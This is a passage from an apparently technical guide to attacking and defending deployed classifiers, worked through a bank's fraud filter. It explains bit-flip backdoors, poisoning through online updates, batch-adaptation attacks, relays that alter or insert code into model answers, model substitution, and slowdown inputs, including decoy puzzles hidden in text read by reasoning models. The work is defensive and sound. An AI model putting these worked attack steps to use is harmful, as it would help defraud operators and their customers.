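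A checksum at loading proves which file the program loaded, provided that the checking program and the reference value are sound. It can detect corrupted downloads, replaced files and the change that the attacker with the stolen password made to the payment filter's constant. The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests a trusted execution environment to protect the model in memory after the check.

### Checking the model while it runs

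Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that the hardware can use to repair damaged data. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer that their Nvidia cards keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, in which case the card flips a fourth bit to correct it and continues with wrong data.

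Error correction was sufficient against GPUHammer, which produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, rarely close together. GPUThor produces between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four types of card. With error correction switched on, an A6000 still had 94 errors that it could detect but not repair and one that it missed, across four memory banks. The detected errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each shut down the card until someone reset it. GPUThor also used such errors to gain full control of the host computer. An attacker with that access can overwrite the whole model instead of flipping single bits.

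Operators should still turn error correction on. It repairs isolated flips and turns most of the others into crashes. In many services, though not in a car, a crash does less harm than a wrong answer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured that error correction slows machine learning tasks by 3% to 10%. *GPUThor* found no flips on the newer cards it tested or on those with other types of memory, so replacing hardware may also help. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing for research, Nvidia has published updated guidance on the attack.

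Rehashing the weights at intervals catches changes made after loading. The program has to hash the copy that the classifier uses, which may be in the graphics card's memory, and read it through the same address table as the classifier. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip a bit between two checks. If the bank checks every ten minutes and handles 100 payments a second, an altered filter will process 30,000 payments on average before the next check. More frequent checks shorten this delay but use more computing time and memory bandwidth. The bank can also limit the damage by running every payment since the last good check through a clean copy of the filter.

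In a known-answer test, the operator sends the classifier fixed inputs whose correct outputs are already recorded. This tests the whole path from input to score, including code that a hash of the weights doesn't cover. The test quickly exposes a model whose accuracy has been badly damaged. Whether it detects a backdoor depends on how often the backdoor changes the output for ordinary inputs. If a DeepPayload backdoor changes the labels of 0.9% of ordinary images, a test with 500 images has a 99% chance of including at least one affected image. If a OneFlip backdoor changes one label in 10,000, the chance is only 5%.

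Comparing scores instead of labels makes the test much more sensitive. After the flip that changes the weight on x3 to −3.5, the payment (1.0, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.25 instead of 0.65. The filter still blocks it, so the label is the same, but the changed score reveals the flip. The comparison needs a small tolerance for rounding differences. Comparing scores can't reveal a backdoor that leaves the scores of all the test inputs unchanged, as DeepPayload's would with a more accurate trigger detector.

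Retraining also disrupts bit-flip attacks, because the attacker no longer knows the weights. After Li, Meng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model a little further, the average success rate of the attacks they had prepared fell to about 13%. The best attack still worked almost every time, but an attacker would have to find out which one it was.

### Teaching a model the wrong thing

An operator who updates a classifier with live data lets outsiders change its parameters without access to the machine. The best-known example involves a chatbot rather than a classifier. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages, which the company blamed on a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is weaker evidence of corrupted learning than its fame suggests, because users got some of the worst messages by telling the bot to repeat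 their words, and Microsoft never published how many of the others came from what it had learned.

Spammers have tried to change Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of their own spam as "not spam", so that the filter would learn to let it through. Elie Bursztein of Google described at least four large attempts between late 2017 and early 2018, but did not say how much they changed the filter's behavior.

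MITRE's ATLAS records an attack that went through a third party, VirusTotal. Security companies use files uploaded to the service to train and update their own detectors. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single sample and uploaded them within a short time. Some of the variants could not run, yet detectors still labelled them as that ransomware. A company that trained on those files would have taught its detector to flag harmless files. The uploader's motive is unknown, and there is no known lasting damage to a detector.

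The payment filter shows how correctly labelled data can do harm. Suppose the bank updates the filter after every payment that turns out to be genuine, using the standard rule for logistic regression:

new weight = old weight − 0.1 × p × input

Here p is the fraud probability that the filter gave the payment, and the constant follows the same rule with an input of 1. A fraudster makes real purchases with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), which score −0.2 and pass. The fraudster pays for them, so the label "genuine" is correct. The first purchase lowers the score of the example payment from 0.8 to 0.72. After 12 purchases, the score is −0.005, and the fraudulent payment passes. In practice, other customers' payments and reports of fraud would pull the weights back, so the fraudster would need more than 12 purchases.

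### Models that adapt to each batch

Some classifiers adjust themselves to incoming data without labels, a technique called test-time adaptation. It helps when conditions change, for example when fog makes every camera image paler. Many versions recalculate the average and spread of the network's internal features from the current batch of inputs, so each input can affect the predictions for the others.

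In 2023, Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by adding a few crafted inputs to a batch, which makes the model mislabel other people's unaltered inputs. An attacker can't do this to a model that handles each input separately. The payment filter could have the same weakness. Suppose the bank allows for busy seasons by subtracting from every x1 the amount by which the batch average exceeds its usual value of 0.3. A fraudster adds nine very large payments, each with x1 = 5, to a batch whose other 91 payments average 0.3. The filter may block all nine, but they still raise the batch average to 0.723. The example payment's score then falls by 2 × 0.423, from 0.8 to −0.046, so the filter lets it through.

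The attack by Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's parameters and the other inputs in the batch, which few outsiders would know. Also in 2023, Cong and colleagues used a surrogate model to craft inputs that damage an adapting model over time. In 2024, Su and colleagues tested attackers under more realistic restrictions and found adaptation methods more robust than the earlier results suggested. One proposed defence replaces the batch average with the median, because nine extreme payments out of 100 would barely move the median. It gives little protection against an attacker who controls most of a batch, so an operator with few customers at night might do better to switch adaptation off during those hours.

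### Updating safely and going back

The simplest protection is to delay updates. The bank can collect payments for several weeks before training on them, which gives customers time to report fraud and analysts time to notice a burst of similar purchases. But the fraudster's 12 purchases are correctly labeled, so their labels won't expose them however long the bank waits. Waiting also makes the filter slower to learn about new kinds of fraud, so a bank may want to add urgent rules by hand in the meantime.

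Limiting each source's influence on the model protects against an attacker who submits many examples from one source. If the bank learns from at most three payments per customer, a fraudster with one account can lower the example payment's score only to 0.56, and needs at least four accounts to get the payment past the classifier. The protection therefore depends on how well the bank checks who may open an account. The limit would also have been hard to apply in the VirusTotal case if the uploader used several identities, but a detector's developer could have counted near-identical samples as one.

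Before releasing an update, the operator can run it on a fixed test set with trusted labels. If the bank's test set includes the example payment, the bank will reject any update that lets that payment pass. The operator should compare each update with a version that people have examined and approved, not just with the previous update. No single purchase lowers the score by more than 0.1, so a rule that allowed changes of up to 0.1 between consecutive updates would accept all 12 updates. If the same rule measured changes from the approved version, it would reject the second update, which brings the total change to 0.16.

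A fixed test set protects only the kinds of input it contains, and it gradually goes out of date. If customers' habits really change, the rule will start to reject good updates. Someone then has to approve new test cases from a source that an attacker can't easily influence.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model when an update turns out to be harmful. The operator has to keep old versions for longer than an attack may go unnoticed. A bank that updates its model every night and keeps 30 versions has no clean one left if it discovers an attack 40 days after it began. The operator also has to record which data went into each version, because retraining the restored model on the same data would bring the problem back.

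Rolling back discards what the model has correctly learned since the earlier version, so the bank may miss more of the latest fraud for a while. The program that refuses old signed models, to stop an attacker from substituting one, also needs an exception for genuine rollbacks. The operator can provide this by signing the old parameters again under a new version number, keeping the signing key off the server that runs the classifier.

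## Answers altered or delayed after the input arrives

In an output attack, the classifier computes the right answer, or would if given enough time, but that answer does not reach the decision in time to affect it. The attacker neither fools the model, as in evasion, nor changes its weights, so a clean model does not protect the operator.

### From the score to the decision

A bank might reason that a sound model gives sound decisions. That follows only if nothing changes between the model's output and the action. The example payment (1.0, 0.4, 0.4) scores 0.8, so the bank should block it, but several other programs handle the score first:

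| Step | What should happen | What an attacker could change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The model's server sends 0.8 to the payment system | The message, to −0.8 | The payment passes |
| Threshold | The payment system blocks scores above 0 | The setting, to 1 | The payment passes with a correct score on record |
| Log | The system records 0.8 and "blocked" | The entry, to −0.8 and "passed" | Investigators and later training runs rely on a false record |
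| Display | An analyst reviewing the case sees 0.8 | The screen, to show 0.08 | The analyst releases the payment |

A hash check of the model file finds nothing wrong in any of these cases. A known-answer test would reveal the new threshold if the bank also checked that the payment system refused the test payment, but it would not reveal an attacker who alters only the answers to their own payments.

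OWASP (2023) calls altering a model's output an output integrity attack in a draft of its *Machine Learning Security Top 10*. In its example, an attacker changes a diagnostic model's output at a hospital and patients get the wrong treatment. The entry lists insiders among the likely attackers. It does not mention thresholds, but OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers them in general terms, warning that an attacker who compromises a model's "input or output logic" can change its behavior or deny its service.

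One protection in the draft is to check results for unexpected values. This would catch a fraud probability of 1.7, but not one changed from 0.69 to 0.31.

### Signed answers and logs

The usual protection against interception is an authenticated, encrypted channel such as TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. But TLS protects a message only between the two ends of one connection. If a bank buys fraud scores through a reseller, there are two connections, and the reseller decrypts each answer before passing it on. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in services that relay requests to language models. The relay can change an answer without breaking any encryption, because the customer has authorized it to read the traffic.

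Some relays abuse this position. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found that one of the 28 paid relays they tested and eight of the 400 free ones inserted malicious code into answers. They bought the paid relays from online storefronts and collected the free ones from public communities, so these rates are weak evidence about established resellers.

If the supplier digitally signs its answer, the reseller can still read the answer before passing it to the bank but can't change it without invalidating the signature. When Luo and colleagues added signatures to a widely used relay program, the customer's software rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones. Signing added 0.0167% to the response time.

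A signature on the word "pass" alone would be nearly useless, because an attacker could reuse it. The signed message should also contain:

- A hash of the input. Otherwise an attacker could attach the "pass" from a grocery purchase to a fraudulent payment.
- The time, and a random number that the bank sent with its request. Otherwise an attacker could replay the answer that an identical payment received last month, before the bank updated its filter.
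- The versions of the model and the threshold, so that the bank can notice if the supplier applied an outdated rule.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) develops such a scheme for language model services. It puts each message into a standard form before signing, so harmless changes such as extra spaces don't invalidate the signature. A customer can also require a signature, and a service that can't provide one must then report an error. Without this rule, a relay could remove the signature and the customer might not notice.

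A signature protects an answer only up to the point where the signature is checked. If the supplier signs the score and the bank applies its own threshold, an attacker can still change the decision by changing the threshold. It is safer to sign the final decision and check the signature in the program that carries it out.

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging who used the model and when, together with the inputs and outputs, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. In an append-only log, each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party. The deposited hash can reveal only changes made to earlier entries after the deposit. If an attacker alters a score before it is logged, the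 log will contain the wrong score. Keeping one log at the model and another at the payment system, and comparing them, would reveal the difference.

### A signature does not identify the model

A signature proves that the holder of a key sent an answer, but not which model computed it. Suppose the bank's supplier replaces the payment filter with the cheaper formula z = 2x1 − 1.2 and keeps the old version number in its signed answers. Every signature is still valid. Guan acknowledges that a signature from a dishonest service proves only that the service signed.

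Suppliers can save money by substituting a smaller model, and there is evidence that some sellers of access to language models do this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in the code for 187 research papers. They tested 24 models offered by three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was 83.82% accurate through the official service and about 37% accurate through the unofficial ones. The fingerprints do not prove which model was running, and a drop in accuracy can have other causes, but customers get worse answers whatever the cause.

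Substitution is harder to detect when the replacement is similar to the original. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to distinguish language models from their quantized versions, which cost less to run. Classifiers trained to recognize a model by its writing were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, a test comparing the distributions of many answers flagged the supplier no more often than it would flag an honest one.

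Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each word works better, according to Cai and colleagues. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, and many services don't return these probabilities.

Audits have since become cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to pick from a short list, such as a set of numbers, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They then compare the pattern of choices with the official service's. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In tests on 16 models, the method reliably detected when one had been completely replaced by another. However, it can raise a false alarm when the seller runs the right model with different settings, and a dishonest seller who recognizes the test questions can evade it by sending only those to the real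 model.

Substitution should be easier to detect in a classifier with fixed weights, because the same input always gets the same score, apart from rounding. The customer can keep a list of test inputs with their correct scores, but has to choose them well. The example payment can't be used to detect the switch because it scores 0.8 on both the payment filter and the cheaper formula, whereas the payment (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) can, because it scores −0.2 on the filter and 0.4 on the cheaper formula. The customer should also change the test inputs regularly and make them look like ordinary payments, so that the supplier can't single them out.

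### Rechecking a sample

Someone who has a trusted copy of the model can recompute some of the answers. If a share f of all answers is wrong and the auditor rechecks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are altered, recomputing 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. The number of rechecks does not depend on how many answers there are, as long as there are many more than 300. A bank that handles 100 payments a second could check a day's 8.64 million payments for alterations at the 1% rate by recomputing 300 of them.

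To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered answer, the auditor must recheck about 3/f answers chosen at random, where f is the fraction altered. If an attacker alters one answer in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 rechecks. If a fraudster alters only ten of a bank's roughly ten million payments in a day, 300 rechecks have about a 0.03% chance of including one. Sampling therefore works well against a supplier who cuts costs on many answers, but it is likely to miss a thief who needs only a few. The bank can improve its odds by rechecking every large payment.

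The auditor must choose the sample after the supplier has signed the answers, because otherwise the supplier could compute only the sampled answers honestly. The auditor also has to allow for small differences between the supplier's results and its own. When Cai and colleagues generated text on their own machines with the same models and settings as several commercial services, the outputs never matched exactly. A classifier's scores should differ much less, but a tolerance of 0.01 would hide a change from 0.005 to −0.005, which is enough to let a payment through.

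### Proving every answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the supplier translates the model's calculation into equations and computes a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The customer can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Additions and multiplications are easy to translate, but steps such as setting negative numbers to zero take extra work.

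Hiding the weights matters most for a large model whose supplier won't give an auditor a copy.

Proofs take far longer to compute than the answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times for published systems and measured slowdowns of 92 to 143 times on its own small networks. The next table draws on *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) for the image classifier, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) for the GPT-2 language models, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for Llama-2. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

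| Model | Proof system | Time to compute the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters | zkCNN | 88.3 seconds per image |
| VGG-16 | zkPyTorch | 2.2 seconds per image |
| GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens of text | The one in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 104 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens of text | The same | 526 seconds |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | zkLLM | 388.3 seconds |

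Newer systems are faster. In November 2026, *Sable* took 92 seconds to prove a language model's processing of about 4,000 tokens, although its proofs do not yet hide the weights. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. As of mid-August, outsiders could not rerun that test.

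Proving takes 2.2 seconds per image, which is fast enough for an insurer to prove how its classifier labelled a photo of a damaged car. A service that labels 100 images a second would need 220 provers running at once, and 2.2 seconds is too long a delay for automatic braking in a car.

Checking only part of each calculation takes much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the supplier commits to every intermediate value in the network, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2. The supplier then reveals the values along one path through the network, and the customer checks them in 12.44 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations for only a sample of the layers, and tests this on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

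If a supplier tampers with one of 80 layers and the customer checks eight at random for each answer, the chance of catching it is 10% on any one answer and 96% over 30 answers. A supplier who swaps in a different model changes nearly every layer, so a single check will usually be enough.

Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, is an intermediate option between sampling and full proofs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes it for relays as well, so that customers can check which program handles their messages.

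| Method | What the customer learns | What the customer still has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who sent the answer | The supplier | Almost none |
| Attestation | Which program and model the hardware loaded | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access | 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second in Cai and colleagues' test |
| Rechecking a sample | Whether many answers are wrong | The auditor's copy of the model | One extra computation per sampled answer |
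| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model gave this answer | The proof system and its software | 10 to 1,000 times the original computation |

Attestation is the most practical choice for a busy service, unless the supplier might attack the hardware. None of the four methods covers a threshold or a display that the customer controls.

### Inputs that take too long

An attacker can also delay a model's answer without changing it. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. One version of their search measures only response time. It starts with random inputs, times the model's response to each, keeps the inputs that took longest, combines and alters them, and repeats.

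Language models were especially vulnerable to sponge examples. They split text into tokens, and a string of rare characters produces more tokens than ordinary words of the same length. Many models compare each token with every other, so a text that splits into 400 tokens instead of 100 needs 16 times as many comparisons. A translation model may also respond with a very long output. Sponge examples often increased the models' time and energy use by a factor of 30, and one increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds.

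The effect on image classifiers was much smaller, because every image has the same size and every answer is a single label. The remaining effect occurs on chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, because a sponge image leaves fewer zeros to skip.

Image classifiers that can stop early are more vulnerable to attacks that slow them down. A multi-exit network has small extra classifiers partway through, and it returns an answer as soon as one of them is confident. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues changed images slightly so that none of the early classifiers was confident. This removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early. When a small device ran the first layers and a server ran the rest, answers took 1.5 to 5 times as long. Adversarial training gave only limited protection.

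*SlowFormer* (2023) extended slowdown attacks to vision transformers that save time by skipping unimportant parts of an image. In some cases, a patch covering 8% of the image raised the computation to its maximum. Reasoning language models, which some operators now use to label content, can take even longer. *OverThink* (2025) hid decoy puzzles in the text such models read and slowed them by up to 46 times.

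The payment filter has no early exits, but a bank might add a larger model for difficult cases. Suppose the filter takes 1 millisecond and the larger model, which handles any payment scoring within 0.5 of the threshold, takes another 100. If 5% of ordinary payments are that close, the average processing time is 6 milliseconds, and 100 payments a second keep one processor busy 60% of the time. The example payment, at 0.8, gets an immediate answer. Changing each of its inputs by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.45, which sends the payment to the larger model. Adding four such payments a second to the ordinary traffic fills the processor, so the queue grows and delays honest customers' payments as well.

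### Time limits and missing answers

Operators can limit the length of each input and the computation and time allowed for it. Shumailov and colleagues recommend planning for the worst case instead of the average. In the example, the worst case is 101 milliseconds per payment, so the bank would need 11 processors to handle 100 payments a second under any conditions, and would lose the savings from the fast filter. A cheaper option is to put difficult payments in a separate queue and limit how many each account may add, so that an attacker delays fewer other customers.

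When a classifier misses its time limit, the system must act without its answer. If a payment system approves payments that its fraud filter hasn't checked in time, a fraudster can overload the filter and send fraudulent payments while it is down. If the system blocks those payments, someone with a grudge against a shop can overload the filter to turn away the shop's customers.

Past outages are a poor guide to whether a system should pass or block everything during an outage, because an attacker can exploit that choice. Suppose a hypothetical outage affects 1,000 payments, two of them fraudulent, and the bank loses $500 for each fraud it misses and $5 for each honest payment it blocks. Passing everything costs $1,000 and blocking everything costs $4,990, so the bank chooses to pass. A fraudster who learns this can cause an outage and add 50 fraudulent payments. Passing everything then costs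 $26,000, while blocking everything still costs $4,990.

To avoid treating every payment alike, the bank could run a fallback classifier, z = 2x1 − 1.2, inside the payment system, where it needs no network connection or account lookup. It would still block the example payment and pass small purchases. But an attacker who can force the bank to use the fallback can choose which classifier scores a payment. A payment with features (0.55, 0, 1), a modest purchase on a new account with a distant delivery address, scores 0.6 on the main filter and −0.1 on the fallback. The bank therefore has to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main filter, and could hold payments from new accounts until the main filter is back.

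The options depend on the system. A mail service can hold a message for a few minutes, and a car can slow down. A hospital's display should show "no result" rather than a blank field, which staff might mistake for a normal finding.

Programmers sometimes choose a default for missing answers without noticing. If the payment system stores a missing score as 0, the payment passes, because the filter blocks only scores above 0. The same happens when a relay strips a required signature and the software treats the rejected answer as an empty one. Operators can find these mistakes by switching the classifier off in a test and watching what the rest of the system does.

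## What real attackers do and how operators choose protections

No operator can afford every protection, so each has to decide which attacks to prepare for. One guide is what attackers have actually done.

### Crimes on record

In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for several US states. The attackers wanted the unemployment benefits the states were paying during the pandemic. Vassilev and colleagues report that some wore masks, while others used deepfakes or showed the camera pictures or videos of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get the same service to accept fake driver's licenses, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

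The 80,000 are attempts that ID.me noticed. The figure doesn't show how many others succeeded, or how many people were behind the attempts.

The best evidence on attackers' methods comes from a company that detects phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined pages that had left the company's classifier uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese's team identified 100 of the 4,600 uncertain pages as adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

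These data don't show that about 2% of phishing pages are adversarial. The researchers' slides list 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 and report that only a small subset was examined closely. The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind blocks pages with a high score, passes those with a low score, and sends the rest to human analysts. A page crafted to get a low score would never reach an analyst, so nobody would count it.

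Draganovic and colleagues also showed 126 people pages that had evaded the detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants recognized other pages as fake. An operator can therefore prioritize the pages that fool both the classifier and its users.

### Demonstrations and surveys

Many of the cases in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue are researchers' demonstrations, including attacks on Cylance's malware detector and on a Palo Alto Networks detector for malware traffic. Vassilev and colleagues state that these did not lead to attacks in the wild. The malicious PDF that researchers sent through Gmail is another such demonstration.

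*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the ATLAS cases and other supposedly real-world attacks. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. Such demonstrations prove that a weakness exists but provide little evidence of how often criminals use it.

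Surveys can reach incidents that never became public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, and described the following:

| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attacks, such as botnets | 4 |
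| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five machine learning cases are uncertain. Two of the evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one poisoning report, employees of the company's partner, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data. If all the unclear replies and data breaches also involved attacks on models, the total would be 20. The share of participants who had experienced such an attack is therefore between 4% and 14%. The researchers recruited this sample largely through online communities and direct messages.

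*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders can access. Companies usually let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or allow neither. All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible in at least some cases, but researchers often assume more queries, or more control over training data, than companies allow. Companies' datasets also tend to have fewer features than researchers' datasets. This can favor the defender, because an attacker with fewer features to alter has to change each one more.

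In a more recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background worried more about attacks on models. The survey adds little because 12 people are too few to estimate how common attacks are.

All these sources probably miss many attacks. A company may not disclose an incident because it wants to protect its reputation, and a successful evasion looks like an ordinary error in the log. Membership inference and model extraction may leave no visible damage. But operators can also mistake accidents for attacks, as the vehicle cases show, so the true number of attacks could be higher or lower than the number reported.

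### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some practitioners conclude from this record that research on gradient-based attacks has little to do with security. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Investigators have found no crime in which the attacker computed gradients.
2. Attackers therefore don't use gradients, and won't as long as simpler methods work.
3. Defences such as adversarial training help only against attackers who do.
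4. These defences cost accuracy and computing power.
5. Operators who buy them are therefore wasting their money.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They add that attackers may be computing gradients even though no one can prove it yet. The operator sees only the finished input, which rarely shows how the attacker found it.

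There is better evidence that simple methods are enough. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so query counts alone would leave out much of the effort an attack takes. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that ordinary methods of hiding objects from military AI can be cheaper, more practical and often more effective.

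*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't designed for them to query, and the features constrain one another. Defences against gradient-based attacks therefore add a large burden there and achieve little. These reasons depend on the attacker's lack of access, so they don't apply to a model in a phone app, which anyone can download and study.

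Attackers' behaviour in 2022 is also weak evidence of what they will do when the tools get cheaper. Gradient attacks once required a specialist, but by 2025 an AI agent could break some published defences for a few dollars each.

Attackers may also change methods when an operator blocks the easy ones. Suppose a fraud is worth $2,000, a printed photo that fools the face check costs $10, and a computed pattern that also fools it costs $500. Nobody will pay for the pattern while the photo works. If the operator learns to detect photos, the pattern still leaves a profit of $1,500. The operator should block photos first, but that alone won't stop a fraudster who can afford the pattern.

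Testing a classifier with gradient-based attacks can also help against attackers who don't use gradients, because it can find weaknesses that simpler attacks exploit. The gradient of the payment filter shows that its score depends most on x1, the size of the purchase. A fraudster who knows nothing about the filter might split the example payment into two smaller ones, each with x1 = 0.5. Each would score −0.2 and pass. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* models an attacker who also works without gradients, trying random changes to a file and keeping the best ones.

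That reply supports gradient-based testing more than adversarial training. A classifier trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone crops the image or puts on a wig. Most operators should therefore run gradient-based tests, which are fairly cheap, but defend against known simple attacks before paying for adversarial training. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly ask operators to weigh the costs of attacks and defences, and see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge.

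### Comparing what a protection saves and costs

An operator can begin by listing what an attacker might want: a particular decision, a copy of the model, or information about the training data. The operator can then work out which attackers can reach the inputs, the query interface, the machine or the output channel. A protection is worth considering only if it blocks a route that one of these attackers can use to get something of value.

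A rough estimate of a protection's yearly benefit is

N × L × (s₀ − s₁) − C − H

where N is the number of attacks a year, L is the loss from each successful one, and s₀ and s₁ are the attackers' success rates without and with the protection. C is the cost of running it, and H is the harm from any extra errors it causes for honest users.

Suppose a bank faces 2,000 attacks a year that each cost it $100 if they succeed, and a more robust filter would cut their success rate from 50% to 20%. The new filter would save the bank $60,000 a year. But if it also wrongly blocked an extra 0.1% of the bank's 10 million honest payments a year, and each blocked payment lost the bank $100 in business, those errors would cost $1 million. The bank would do better to keep its old filter and look for a protection that affects fewer honest customers.

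The number of attacks is the hardest part to estimate, because attacks are under-reported and attackers respond to the protections they meet. An operator can instead calculate how many attacks would justify the cost of a protection. In this example, the robust filter would need to face more than 33,000 attacks a year to be worth using, even if it cost nothing to run.

### A payment filter and a door lock

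The bank runs its filter behind an API, an interface through which shops' software submits payments and gets decisions. The other operator makes a camera-equipped door lock that opens when its classifier recognizes a member of the household. Customers own their locks, so anyone can buy one and take it apart.

| | Payment filter | Door lock |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker may want | An approved payment | An open door, the model, or faces from the training data |
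| What an attacker can reach | Payment details and decisions | The camera, and all the hardware of a lock they have bought |
| Harm from a wrong refusal | A lost sale | The owner has to use a key |
| Useful early protections | Account limits, human review, confirmation by phone | A depth sensor, a limit on failed attempts, signed updates |
| Protections that do little | A hardware enclave against crafted payments | Query monitoring against an attacker with their own lock |

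The bank can see every payment, so monitoring is a natural first step. Hiding the scores is easy but doesn't keep such a simple model secret, since an attacker can copy it with 30 label-only queries. Limiting declined payments per account makes those queries harder to make. The bank also needs to check that no one has tampered with the model or its threshold.

The lock maker has to assume that attackers know the model. A thief can buy a lock, read its classifier or test patterns on it at home, and then use a successful pattern on other people's doors. Real attackers can therefore get the model's gradients, so the maker should run gradient-based tests early. It should also test printed photos and masks, because most thieves will try those first. It shouldn't train the model on customers' private photos without a strong reason, since every buyer gets a copy of the trained model.

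### Human review and a second check

Human reviewers can deal with cases where the classifier's answer is too uncertain to act on. Suppose a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment each cost the bank $100. The best simple rule is then to block payments with a fraud probability p above 0.5, as the payment filter does. Now suppose that an analyst can phone the customer at a cost of $30, which stops 90% of frauds and no honest payments. The expected cost of each choice is

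pass: 100p  block: 100(1 − p)  phone: 30 + 10p

Phoning is cheapest when p is between about 0.33 and 0.64, which corresponds to a score between −0.69 and 0.56. The example payment, with a score of 0.8, is still blocked automatically. The altered version, which scored −0.005, used to pass but now leads to a phone call. To avoid the call, the fraudster has to lower the score to −0.69, which takes a change of 0.43 in each input instead of 0.229.

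This calculation assumes that the filter's probabilities are accurate, but attackers can make them wrong. A fraudster who knows the limits will send payments that score just below −0.69, so more of these payments will be fraudulent than the filter predicts. The analysts should also check a random sample of the payments that the filter passed with confidence. Otherwise the bank has the same blind spot as the phishing detector. The bank also has to keep attackers from filling the analysts' queue with thousands of borderline payments.

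A second check helps most when it relies on different information. Suppose the bank adds the simpler classifier z = 2x1 − 1.2 and blocks any payment that either model rejects. A fraudster who lowers x1 to 0.59 gets a score of −0.02 from both models, and the payment passes. Asking the customer to confirm the payment on a registered phone is a better second check, because a fraudster can't pass it by lowering the amount.

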